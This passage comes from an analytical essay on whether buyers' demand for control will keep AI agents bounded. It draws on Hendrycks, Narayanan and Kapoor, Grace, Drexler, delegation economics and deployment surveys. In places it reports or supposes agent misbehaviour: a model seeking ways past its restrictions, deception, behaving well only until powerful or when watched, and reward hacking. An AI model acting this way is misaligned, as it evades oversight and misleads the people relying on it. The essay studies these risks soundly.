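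Breeders also have limited knowledge of what they are breeding. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". People who knew nothing about genes sometimes bred crops that turned poisonous, as varieties of potato often did. A buyer who can't see an agent's learned goals is in much the same position as those breeders.

Boudry and Friederich still doubt that selfishness could gradually increase over many generations of AI without developers noticing and selecting against it. OpenAI's long-running model lends some support to each side. It looked for ways past its restrictions, which nobody had intended, but the company noticed and added safeguards.

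### Losing influence to obedient agents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments even if every agent does what its owner asks. On this view, these institutions serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, people will earn less and their preferences will have less influence over what firms produce. A government that could live on taxes from AI profits would also depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do.

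Like Hendrycks, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They add that minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions apply to human workers but not to AI. Firms also have less reason to train people for tasks they expect to automate, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

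This drift can happen even if no agent disobeys or seeks power and each one successfully follows the goal its owner gave it. Giving every agent a bounded goal and a working stop button would therefore not prevent it. A retailer might be able to switch off its complaints agent, for example, but not without falling behind competitors that have kept theirs.

The premise about oversight is a forecast about AI much more capable than today's. Kulveit and colleagues support it with general reasoning rather than data on firms that kept or dropped oversight. As with the refund clerk, a firm may be able to stay competitive while people check a small share of decisions, if they check the ones that matter. That would protect the firm from its agents' worst mistakes but do little for people who had lost their wages.

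*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption, common in scenarios of this kind, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose their influence. That assumption may be wrong, because chip factories and data centres need stable states and paying customers. The objection is weaker against the milder scenario, in which the economy grows and people may live comfortably while AI systems make more and more of the decisions.

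### Autonomy and goals

The case for more autonomy is much stronger than the case for open-ended goals. Speed, cost and scale all give firms a reason to let agents do more without asking, and they apply to bounded tasks as much as to open-ended ones. When managers stop writing detailed instructions for the marketing AI and ask it for a whole campaign, it makes more decisions, and access to the bank account gives it wider permissions. But the campaign has an end, and the AI would have an open-ended goal only if the company went on to give it an instruction such as "find new ways to make money", which Hendrycks gives as an example of where the trend may lead.

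Amdahl's law suggests why a company might go that far. Once agents finish tasks in seconds, the slowest step may be a manager thinking of the next task. A standing instruction such as "answer whatever complaints arrive" removes that delay without an open-ended goal, because customers supply the tasks. It doesn't help when nobody supplies them, as in the search for new products or markets, so the commercial case for open-ended goals is strongest there. Even then, the company could have the agent propose ventures and let a manager approve each one. Approval would cause little delay if the ventures are few and large, but a lot if they are small and constant, as in trading.

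The argument is weakest on learned goals. Competition would favour agents that pursue power for themselves only if doing so, or some trait that accompanies it, improved the results that buyers see. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness makes the conclusion look better supported than it is. He counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of humans. By that definition, selfish AIs already exist and sell well. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could just as well say that the genes of cocker spaniels use floppy ears and fluffy fur to manipulate breeders into copying them. Descriptions like these don't help predict behaviour, such as whether a spaniel will bite or whether an agent that replaced a clerk will stop when told.

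## The argument that buyers choose agents they can control

A business that cannot limit or correct its agent loses money on many of the agent's mistakes, and several writers expect this to push the market towards agents that people can control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades while people and organisations stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of instructing AI systems and checking their results. Firms will always be tempted to skip these steps and let an agent do a whole job, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will hold them back, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

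Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" to mean more than a person approving each action. They think that approval at every step destroys most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. Hendrycks expects much the same. But Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many less burdensome controls that a firm would keep. A retailer could let its complaints agent pay refunds without giving it access to the main bank account, make refunds reversible for a day, have the payment system halt if refunds exceed a daily total, and send a clerk only the unusual cases. These controls barely slow down an ordinary refund, so by Amdahl's law the retailer would gain little by removing them.

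### Earning bigger tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system has to do well on unimportant tasks before people trust it with important ones. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They are answering a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more. They think a system so literal-minded would fail long before anyone gave it that much power.

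The managers in Hendrycks's marketing story also hand over bigger jobs after good results on small ones. He thinks the good record makes them complacent, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think this process screens out bad systems. Who is right depends on whether a flaw shows on small tasks. A habit of taking instructions too literally probably would, but a willingness to work around restrictions might not show there or in a buyer's trial.

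One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how a flaw can go unnoticed at one stage and surface at the next. The health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It is a good reason for caution, but hospitals were already using the tool by the time the flaw came to light.

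Screening is harder still if an agent behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's inner workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and layer defences so that one catches what another misses. AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It accepts that such controls suit AI of roughly human ability, but doubts that they would hold for long after that. It compares them to a good password, which keeps out ordinary criminals but not a national intelligence agency.

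A retailer choosing a complaints agent doesn't need to settle that dispute, because nobody is offering it an agent with the powers of an intelligence agency. The retailer has more reason to worry about ordinary faults that tests miss, like those OpenAI found in its long-running model.

### How hard an agent should try

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts considers how much goal-directedness buyers would want. Grace starts from the idea of a utility maximiser, a system that always takes whichever action it expects to score highest on a fixed measure. Instrumental convergence applies in full to such a system, which is why utility maximisers appear so often in arguments about catastrophe. But many systems push towards a result without being anything like a utility maximiser.

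Her example is a thermostat. A simple one keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by turning the heating up and down. A better one adjusts the heat more cleverly, and an even better one also controls the windows. A system much further along this line takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, which might mean upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire.

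Grace calls any system that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser a pseudo-agent. This includes people, since no physical system could do all the calculation that true maximising requires. A weak pseudo-agent is even less of a maximiser than a person. It makes some result much more likely, but it doesn't search for new ways to bring it about or modify itself to pursue it more consistently. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". With well-chosen rules, the robot would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't invent a strange new way of tidying or redesign itself.

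Buyers want some goal-directedness because it lets them name a result and leave the agent to work out the steps. A weak pseudo-agent provides some of this benefit and a maximiser provides more. But the measure a buyer specifies rarely matches exactly what the buyer wants, and the mismatch does more harm the harder an agent optimises for that measure. Suppose a retailer tells its complaints agent to spend as little as possible on refunds. A weak pseudo-agent turns down claims for furniture the shop never sold. A more inventive agent keeps asking for photographs of the damage until customers give up. An extreme one might drive away all the shop's customers so that there are no refunds to pay. Grace concludes that the most profitable agent is probably somewhere between a weak pseudo-agent and a maximiser, achieving a lot of what its user wants without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

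She argues that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who try to advance the company in ways nobody foresaw, though she calls this evidence minor and anecdotal. That seems right for a refund clerk but less true of a sales director or a head of research, whom companies hire partly for their initiative. The comparison therefore supports tight limits on agents better for routine work than for senior work.

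Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly sceptical of agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle one spot hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world situations, and a buyer has no reason to keep an ineffective agent.

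Grace's reasoning, however, assumes no great advance in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. If developers became much better at it, pursuing a goal hard would do less damage, and buyers would have reason to choose more goal-directed agents. Some safety research could therefore lead buyers to choose more autonomous agents.

Critics of Grace's argument worry more about systems that change themselves than about systems that buyers choose. They rely on coherence arguments, according to which an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to make itself more consistent, until it resembles a maximiser. Grace agrees that some such pressure exists but doubts that it reliably produces a maximiser. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers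 pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. It is still as inconsistent as before, because it prefers apples to bananas but also prefers pears, which it now rates the same as bananas, to apples.

Critics answer that a very capable system could quickly revise itself many times and would stop only when it found nothing left to correct. This disagreement depends largely on who makes the next version of an agent. Buyers' preferences have little effect if the agent makes it alone, but trust and reliability count for much more if companies make it and have to sell it.

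### Services that finish

Neither of these arguments gives buyers much reason to prefer goals that end. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) comes closer to giving one. It starts from what customers pay for, such as a translation, a car journey or a spacecraft design, and calls each of these a service. In a talk at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference, Drexler described AI systems as doing what someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He argues that a large enough collection of services could do anything a single general agent could, including developing new services, so he sees little practical reason to build a general agent that modifies itself and pursues its own aims.

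Drexler also argues that competition makes agents concentrate on their tasks, leaving well-optimised components with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He thinks improving a system's performance on a bounded task means tightening the limits on its behaviour. Any computing that a translation system spends on something other than translating makes it slower or more expensive, so developers who want to win customers will cut it out.

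Some writers on AI risk worry that a powerful agent given a very broad aim, such as curing cancer, might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Different AI systems could do each of them, so nobody would treat the research as one job for one agent. Law and regulation already require people to oversee the riskiest parts. He thinks human oversight is also part of the service customers want, because a designer who never consults the client is likely to design the wrong thing.

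Drexler accepts that people will hand over decisions that need great speed, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading, but he doesn't expect them to hand over strategic decisions. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Even a slow choice can allow for a fast response. For example, the United States has spent decades planning a nuclear strategy that provides for immediate retaliation. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep the final choice, because they gain little by giving it up and take on more risk the more they give up.

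His point about efficiency assumes that the buyer has asked for a bounded task. If a company told an agent to make as much money as it could, the same competitive pressure would remove whatever didn't help it do so. The case for bounded goals therefore depends on managers wanting to choose each venture themselves, which is least likely when ventures are small and frequent.

Today's products only partly resemble the specialised components that Drexler describes. A typical agent has a narrow job, but the model underneath is general and serves many other products. Drexler thinks a system can know a great deal about the world and still keep to its task, and many current agents do. But developers have little reason to remove everything irrelevant to refunds from a model that also has to write software and plan holidays.

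### Six premises

None of these writers sets out the case as a formal argument, but together they rely on six premises.

1. Control is worth more to buyers than the extra freedom they could give an agent.
2. Buyers bear the cost when an agent fails.
3. Buyers learn of failures and react to them.
4. Buyers of this kind decide which agents exist.
5. Choosing controllable agents keeps agents' goals bounded.
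6. The buyers remain human.

If the first four premises are true, the market favours controllable agents. The fifth extends this conclusion to limited tasks, and the market will keep favouring controllable agents only if the sixth is true.

An agent with no freedom would be useless, so control can be worth more than additional freedom only once an agent has a certain amount. Grace expects that amount to be somewhere in the middle, and Drexler accepts that it is much higher where speed decides who wins. Hendrycks could agree with both and still expect trouble if competition raised it a little every year.

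The argument's largest concessions are about who bears the losses from failures. Grace expects buyers to choose more agency than is best for society, because some side effects will harm other people. Suppose a retailer uses a pushier agent to handle complaints. The agent saves the retailer $1,000 a week but costs it $400 in corrections and lost business. Customers also lose $800 in refunds they were entitled to but gave up claiming. The retailer keeps the agent because it is $600 better off, although the retailer and its customers together are $200 worse off.

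Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition has often made industries less safe. Their examples include fire safety in American clothing factories, hygiene in meatpacking, and steamboats. Companies could leave other people to bear the harm from poor safety, and customers found it hard to judge how safe a product was. In their account, these races ended when regulation made companies bear the consequences themselves. They think market forces will often be enough for AI, as with self-driving cars, where the more careful companies have tended to do better. They want regulation to fill the gaps. They admit that a deployer could be so large that it did catastrophic damage before its own losses put it out of business. The prediction that badly controlled AI won't make business sense therefore depends partly on regulation.

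Buyers can react to a failure only if they can tell that the agent caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where a crash is obvious and quickly damages a company's reputation, with social media. Critics have blamed the algorithms that choose what people see for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm they cause, and the companies have had little commercial reason to change them. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Drexler adds that customers don't complain about harmful services they enjoy, such as games that AI has made more addictive. Even a visible failure may not put people off. The AI Futures Project points out that after the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, its owners took it down briefly and then brought it back, and millions of people kept using it.

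The claim that careful buyers decide which agents exist has attracted the most criticism. According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious organisations, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. The group cites a study that found 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, although a hospital would take months to approve an official system. These doctors still decide on the treatment themselves, so the figure is weak evidence about whether people will give up control, but it does show that a technology can spread through an organisation without the organisation choosing it. The group also thinks the buyers who matter most will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and a different kind of competition.

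People who want to cause harm don't behave like cautious businesses either. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) discusses whether AI is a normal technology. In a reply on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Kapoor and Narayanan say he agrees with them about AI's slow effect on jobs but is much more worried than they are about its dangers. They point out that their argument about slow adoption was never meant to cover misuse, since an attacker doesn't need to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Against misuse, they rely on stronger defences throughout society, such as better computer security in schools and hospitals.

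Drexler also thinks that someone will probably build general, self-directed agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want them. Buyers' choices can keep a design rare, but they can't stop a determined developer from building it. Rarity is enough to limit the damage from most products, but not from an agent that could copy itself and cover its own costs.

The argument is weakest on bounded goals, because an agent can be easy to stop and still have a goal that never ends, as the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop did. Grace's illustration of a good outcome includes AI systems that try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, planning and forecasting as a diligent manager would, without doing anything shocking. That goal is open-ended, so she is predicting moderate behaviour whatever the goal. Drexler predicts bounded tasks, but he admits that people may well build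 agents with open-ended goals and says that "money-maximizers" would present especially difficult problems.

All these writers assume that a person or an organisation run by people makes the final choice. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out. But in his account AI systems also develop other AI systems, and that work includes selecting components. A retailer might let its complaints agent choose among several courier-booking agents. The retailer is careful because it has its own money and reputation to lose, but its complaints agent will be careful only if its instructions or training make it so.

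## How much freedom a careful buyer would give an agent

Even a retailer that pays for every mistake its complaints agent makes will leave some of the agent's work unchecked, because checking costs money too. Managers also have to decide how much of their staff's work to check, and economists have a standard account of that choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A company's board has the right to reject the executives' plans, but a board that knows much less than the executives will usually approve whatever they propose.

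In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates, and each can put effort into investigating. The subordinate's favourite project earns the boss a fraction α of what her own favourite would earn, so α measures how closely their interests agree. If the boss has done her research, she picks her favourite. If she hasn't, she does best to approve what the subordinate suggests, because his project is worth something to her and a blind choice could be disastrous. A sensible supervisor with too much to supervise will therefore approve many suggestions without checking them.

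Giving the subordinate formal authority makes him work harder, because nobody can overrule him once he has done the research. But he will sometimes choose a project that suits him better than it suits his boss. Aghion and Tirole conclude that she should delegate decisions that matter little to her or on which she can trust him, and keep the ones she already knows a lot about. They think this fits how large firms tend to leave purchasing to their divisions but keep advertising and long-term investment at headquarters.

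The main reason for delegating doesn't apply to AI agents. Overruling a refund agent doesn't discourage it, so the retailer can keep the right to overrule and stop it without losing any effort, and only has to decide how often to use that right. On this reasoning, a careful buyer would want an agent that is both highly autonomous and easy to stop. But in the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's keeps information from her because she would use it to overrule him. An agent whose learned goals differed enough from the retailer's aims might similarly give the clerk a misleading account of the refund it wants approved.

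### Supervisors who stop paying attention

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a firm with an AI system and a human employee. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability E and otherwise finds nothing. The employee investigates too, but the better the AI is, the less his research matters and the less of it he does. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

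The effect can be large enough that a firm is better off without a good AI. In a simple version of their model, when the AI has the last word, the employee's chance of finding his preferred option is 1 − E, where E is the AI's chance of success. Suppose that option is worth 90% as much to the firm as its best one. Without an AI, the employee always finds it, and the firm gets 90% of the maximum. With an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, he finds it only 20% of the time, and the firm gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 84%. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time before the firm is better off with it. With the 80% AI, the firm would still be worse off than without one if the employee had the last word.

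Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps employees alert. The result depends on how sharply employees' effort falls as the AI becomes more reliable, and the model leaves out the wages an AI could save, which are probably the retailer's main reason for buying one. But a clerk who approves refunds would also have little reason to look closely after months without seeing a bad one.

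### What an approval is worth

A simple formula can show when approval is worth paying for. It is an illustration and the numbers are invented. A buyer gains by having a person approve an action when

c < p × q × b × L

Here c is the cost of one approval, p is the chance the action is harmful, q is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, b is the share of the loss the buyer bears, and L is the loss. The right-hand side is the average loss an approval saves the buyer.

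Suppose an approval costs $0.50 of a clerk's time, the clerk catches 80% of harmful actions, and each harmful action does $5,000 of damage. The harmful action might be refunding a fraudster for an expensive order, where the retailer bears the whole loss, or leaking customers' bank details, where the customers bear most of it.

| | p | b | Saving to the retailer per approval | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
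| Error-prone agent, retailer bears the loss | 0.1% | 100% | $4.00 | Yes |
| Better agent, retailer bears the loss | 0.005% | 100% | $0.20 | No |
| Error-prone agent, others bear most of the loss | 0.1% | 10% | $0.40 | No |

Agents can therefore gain autonomy for two reasons. The retailer with the better agent drops the approval because mistakes have become rare, and almost nobody is worse off. The other retailer drops it because customers bear 90% of the loss, even though its agent makes mistakes as often as before and each approval would still prevent $4.00 of harm. An outsider would see an agent that acts without asking in both cases, so a rise in the number of such agents is weak evidence that agents have become safer.

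The share b depends heavily on liability law, but also on the buyer's wealth. A retailer with $1 million in assets that causes $10 million of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, whatever a court decides. Under the formula, small firms therefore have the least reason to guard against the largest disasters.

A careful buyer also has to estimate p, which is difficult when p is small. If the retailer bears the whole loss, approvals cost more than they save once fewer than one action in 8,000 is harmful. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate is below that, the retailer would need to see about 24,000 actions without a harmful one. At 100 refunds a day, this would take eight months, and an update to the underlying model could make the record out of date.

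Buyers shouldn't assume that p falls as fast as agents' abilities grow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent models were more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliable models were those that gave consistent results when repeating a task, coped with small changes in wording or circumstances, and could tell when they were likely to fail. The paper measures harm separately, as the chance of a violation multiplied by its severity, much like p × L, and leaves it out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. The main finding therefore concerns mistakes in general, and a model could still have become less likely to make harmful ones.

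### Limiting the damage instead

Approvals reduce the number of harmful actions that go through, but narrower permissions can be a much cheaper protection because they reduce L, the damage each harmful action can do. Suppose the payment system refuses any refund above $50 unless a clerk approves it, and that 100 of every 1,000 refunds exceed that limit. The table compares three arrangements for the error-prone agent when the retailer bears the whole loss.

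| Per 1,000 refunds | Cost of approvals | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no approvals | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A clerk approves every refund | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $50 cap, a clerk approves larger refunds | $50 | $145 | $195 |

With the cap, the agent settles nine in ten complaints on its own, and the retailer still loses far less than if a clerk had reviewed every one. A clerk who sees a tenth as many complaints may also examine each one more carefully.

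Limits work only against harm that somebody has thought of. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that if a boss and an employee both know in advance that a project would hurt the boss, her best contract rules it out and lets the employee choose among the rest. A retailer can block large refunds and withhold customers' bank details. But an agent might split a large refund into many small ones, so the retailer would also need a daily limit on total refunds.

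Aghion and Tirole describe a way to handle harm that is discovered only afterwards, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without approval, and the boss reviews the result and can reverse it at a cost. If reversing a refund costs the retailer $30 in staff time and goodwill, the retailer will let a $20 mistake stand and reverse a $5,000 one. This preserves most of the agent's speed, but it doesn't work for mistakes that can't be reversed, such as leaking bank details.

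A buyer could also check only the doubtful refunds. Requiring approval for everything the better agent does isn't worthwhile, because each approval saves only $0.20. But suppose the agent could flag 5% of its refunds as doubtful, and these included 80% of the harmful ones. Each approval of a flagged refund would then save $3.20 on average. The agent would have to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, an ability that Rabanser and colleagues call predictability. They list it, along with consistency, among the areas that most urgently need research.

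### Mistakes over many steps

Small risks add up when an agent takes many steps without a check. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) models the chance of finishing n steps without a mistake as sⁿ, where s is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that gets 95% of steps right has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps correctly.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Alenezi calls the result an upper bound because real errors are often correlated and can cascade, but correlated errors can also raise the success rate. An agent that gets every step wrong on one task in 20 and every step right on the others also averages 95% per step, but it completes 95% of its tasks. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can also beat the formula. The 36% is best read as a warning about long tasks, not as a prediction for any product.

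The risk of a harmful action adds up over steps in the same way. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a 20-step task has about a 2% chance of at least one harmful action. To bring the risk for the whole task down to 0.1%, the developer would have to cut the risk per step to 0.005%, the same twentyfold improvement that made approving single refunds a waste of money. Without that improvement, a single approval of the whole 20-step task would save $4.00, provided the clerk caught as much as before. The review would be worth doing even if it took six times as long as approving one refund, because it would then cost $3.00.

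Alenezi's design requires human approval before consequential or irreversible actions, so an agent might spend an hour investigating a complaint and ask for approval once, before it pays. As agents improve, a careful buyer may therefore give them longer tasks and space the approvals further apart without removing them.

### The taste for control

Some people also value being in charge for its own sake, which the formula leaves out. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised an experiment to measure this. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper with the same title, repeated it with 210 participants.

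The player in charge picks one of two projects and pays for effort, which determines the chance of success. She can instead let a partner decide, who may prefer the other project, and she sets the lowest effort she will accept from him. In an example from Buffat and colleagues, keeping the decision gives her a 60% chance of 144 points and otherwise 64, an average of 112. She demands an effort of at least 40 from her partner. That would give her at worst a 40% chance of 140 points and otherwise 100, an average of 116. An effort of 30 would have matched the 112 she gets by deciding herself, so she turns down partners with efforts between 30 and 40 who would have earned her more.

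Her attitude to risk might explain some of this, so the second part of the experiment presents the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to keep or hand over. She states the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. If she asks for more for the lottery that matches delegation, the difference is the amount she was willing to give up to stay in charge. Buffat and colleagues found that this amount was significantly positive and very close to the original result.

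Buffat and colleagues also had pairs of people make the decisions jointly. Pairs who talked a lot and agreed easily put little value on control itself, often too little to distinguish from zero. Pairs who disagreed valued it about twice as much as individuals did. A firm choosing an agent resembles a pair more than a lone player, so a taste for control might have little influence in a well-run company and much more where managers disagree. The other party in these experiments was always a person, and people may feel differently about software. Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, report experiments in France and Japan in which self-reliance was a significant motive, but power and independence from others were not. Someone who wants to rely on herself may be as reluctant to hand a decision to an agent as to a colleague.

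Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would rely on a statistical model. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or the model's, and they learned that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and they made smaller errors and earned more as a result.

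In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could change them by up to 2. Those who chose it with the 2-percentile limit changed its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but do not particularly want more of it.

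This is a problem for the argument that buyers' preference for control is a safeguard. If a small adjustment is enough to reassure people, a developer can win them over with a button that changes very little, and buyers might see little difference between that button and one that can stop the agent in the middle of a payment. However, the experiments involved forecasts of test scores, where people could lose at most a small bonus. A retailer with $5,000 at stake may examine the agent's controls more closely.

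Some people will use an algorithm without that reassurance. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, noting that many rely on software for film recommendations, travel and financial advice. In earlier work, Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record, but turned away from it after seeing it make mistakes. A new buyer may therefore give an agent too much freedom at first and then take back more than the formula would recommend.

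### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, but firms compete on their results in a particular year. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes a loss of $1 million. An approval costs $0.50 and saves $8.00 on average, so it is well worth buying. A retailer that handles 20,000 complaints a year and skips the approvals saves $10,000 annually, and in about four years out of five it has no such loss. In those years its costs are lower than those of a rival that uses approvals, and other firms may copy it.

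If customers leave while a refund waits for approval, c includes that lost business as well as the clerk's time. It could then be several dollars instead of $0.50, and approvals would stop being worth the money much sooner. But reviewing some refunds lets a retailer keep learning how often its agent goes wrong without waiting for a complaint or a loss.

The formula also treats p as a fixed property of the agent. An agent that behaves differently when nobody is checking would have a low p while the retailer was measuring it. If thousands of retailers run agents on the same model, a single flaw could hit all of them in the same week and cause losses that no retailer included in its calculation.

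The formula is hardest to apply to open-ended goals. When the retailer's agent settles complaints, the retailer can list the actions involved, count the mistakes and cap the payments. But an agent told to increase profit may sign contracts, change prices or start a new line of business. The retailer has no record to help it estimate p for actions the agent has never taken, or L for ventures nobody has proposed. A cautious buyer might therefore refuse to set such a goal, while an optimistic one could assume p and L are small and go ahead.

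## How much autonomy buyers of AI agents grant today

Companies keep most of their AI agents on short, closely specified tasks, which may support the view that buyers want control. But programmers who use an agent every day tend to let it run with fewer approvals as they get used to it, and this may support the view that competition gradually reduces control. How strongly each fact supports these views depends on the quality of the evidence and on people's reasons for the limits they set.

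### Short tasks and fixed workflows

Between April and November 2025, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams whose agents were serving real users. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in full use or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said about ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. For a complaints agent, looking up an order might be one step and drafting a message another.

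Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out their agent's sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It chooses only how to do each part. Another team's agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the software itself. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

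The builders said they set these limits because the problems were complex, agents planned unpredictably, and long runs took time. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% who chose compliance and 3% who chose governance. For the 66% of agents that could take minutes or longer to respond, pausing for a person was probably not much of a problem.

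Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep agents controllable, and they think human involvement may last as a design principle. The teams' reasons don't settle whether it will, because a team that stops its agent after five steps to limit mistakes could allow fifty once the agent rarely makes them.

The percentages are rough. With 60 answers, the 68% could be off by about 12 points in either direction even if the respondents were a random sample. Pan and colleagues instead recruited them largely through university events and professional networks, and they advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their main results also cover only agents that reached users. A team that tried a more independent agent and gave up on it would not appear in those results, so the study can't show how often buyers or builders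 reject such agents.

### What different products allow

The most autonomous products on sale go well beyond ten steps. On the five-level scale that Staufer and colleagues use, an agent at level 3 does most of the work but consults the user, and at level 4 the user only approves. They place chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for the user, at levels 4 and 5. On enterprise platforms for building agents, a person designs the agent in detail, at level 1 or 2, and the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5 after an event such as a new email triggers it.

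Products also differ in which actions need the user's approval. Three programming agents in the Index require explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents ask for confirmation only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

These findings are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues because the two groups studied different things. The Index includes only general-purpose products that can act with little oversight, so the insurance agent with its fixed sequence would not qualify. Staufer and colleagues also rated the most capable version of each product that a buyer could readily set up, so their ratings indicate how much autonomy a buyer could grant. A retailer might buy a platform rated as high as level 5 and still have a clerk approve every refund.

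### What company leaders report

Surveys of executives mostly suggest caution. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys, an Indian IT services company, and HfS Research, an advisory firm. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16% had deployed agents across the company, and 12% were comfortable giving them broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS concluded that containment, rather than capability, currently limits agents.

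Deloitte surveyed 501 US business leaders between April and June 2026. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 15% said their companies had many agents working together at scale, and many of those companies used them for low-risk work. When asked what held them back, 72% named poorly organised data and 70% named an inability to trust and govern agents. Yet 61% expected agents to run most of their processes with little or no human involvement by 2030. Most of these leaders seem to regard today's limits as temporary, though only 16% thought their processes were ready for that much autonomy.

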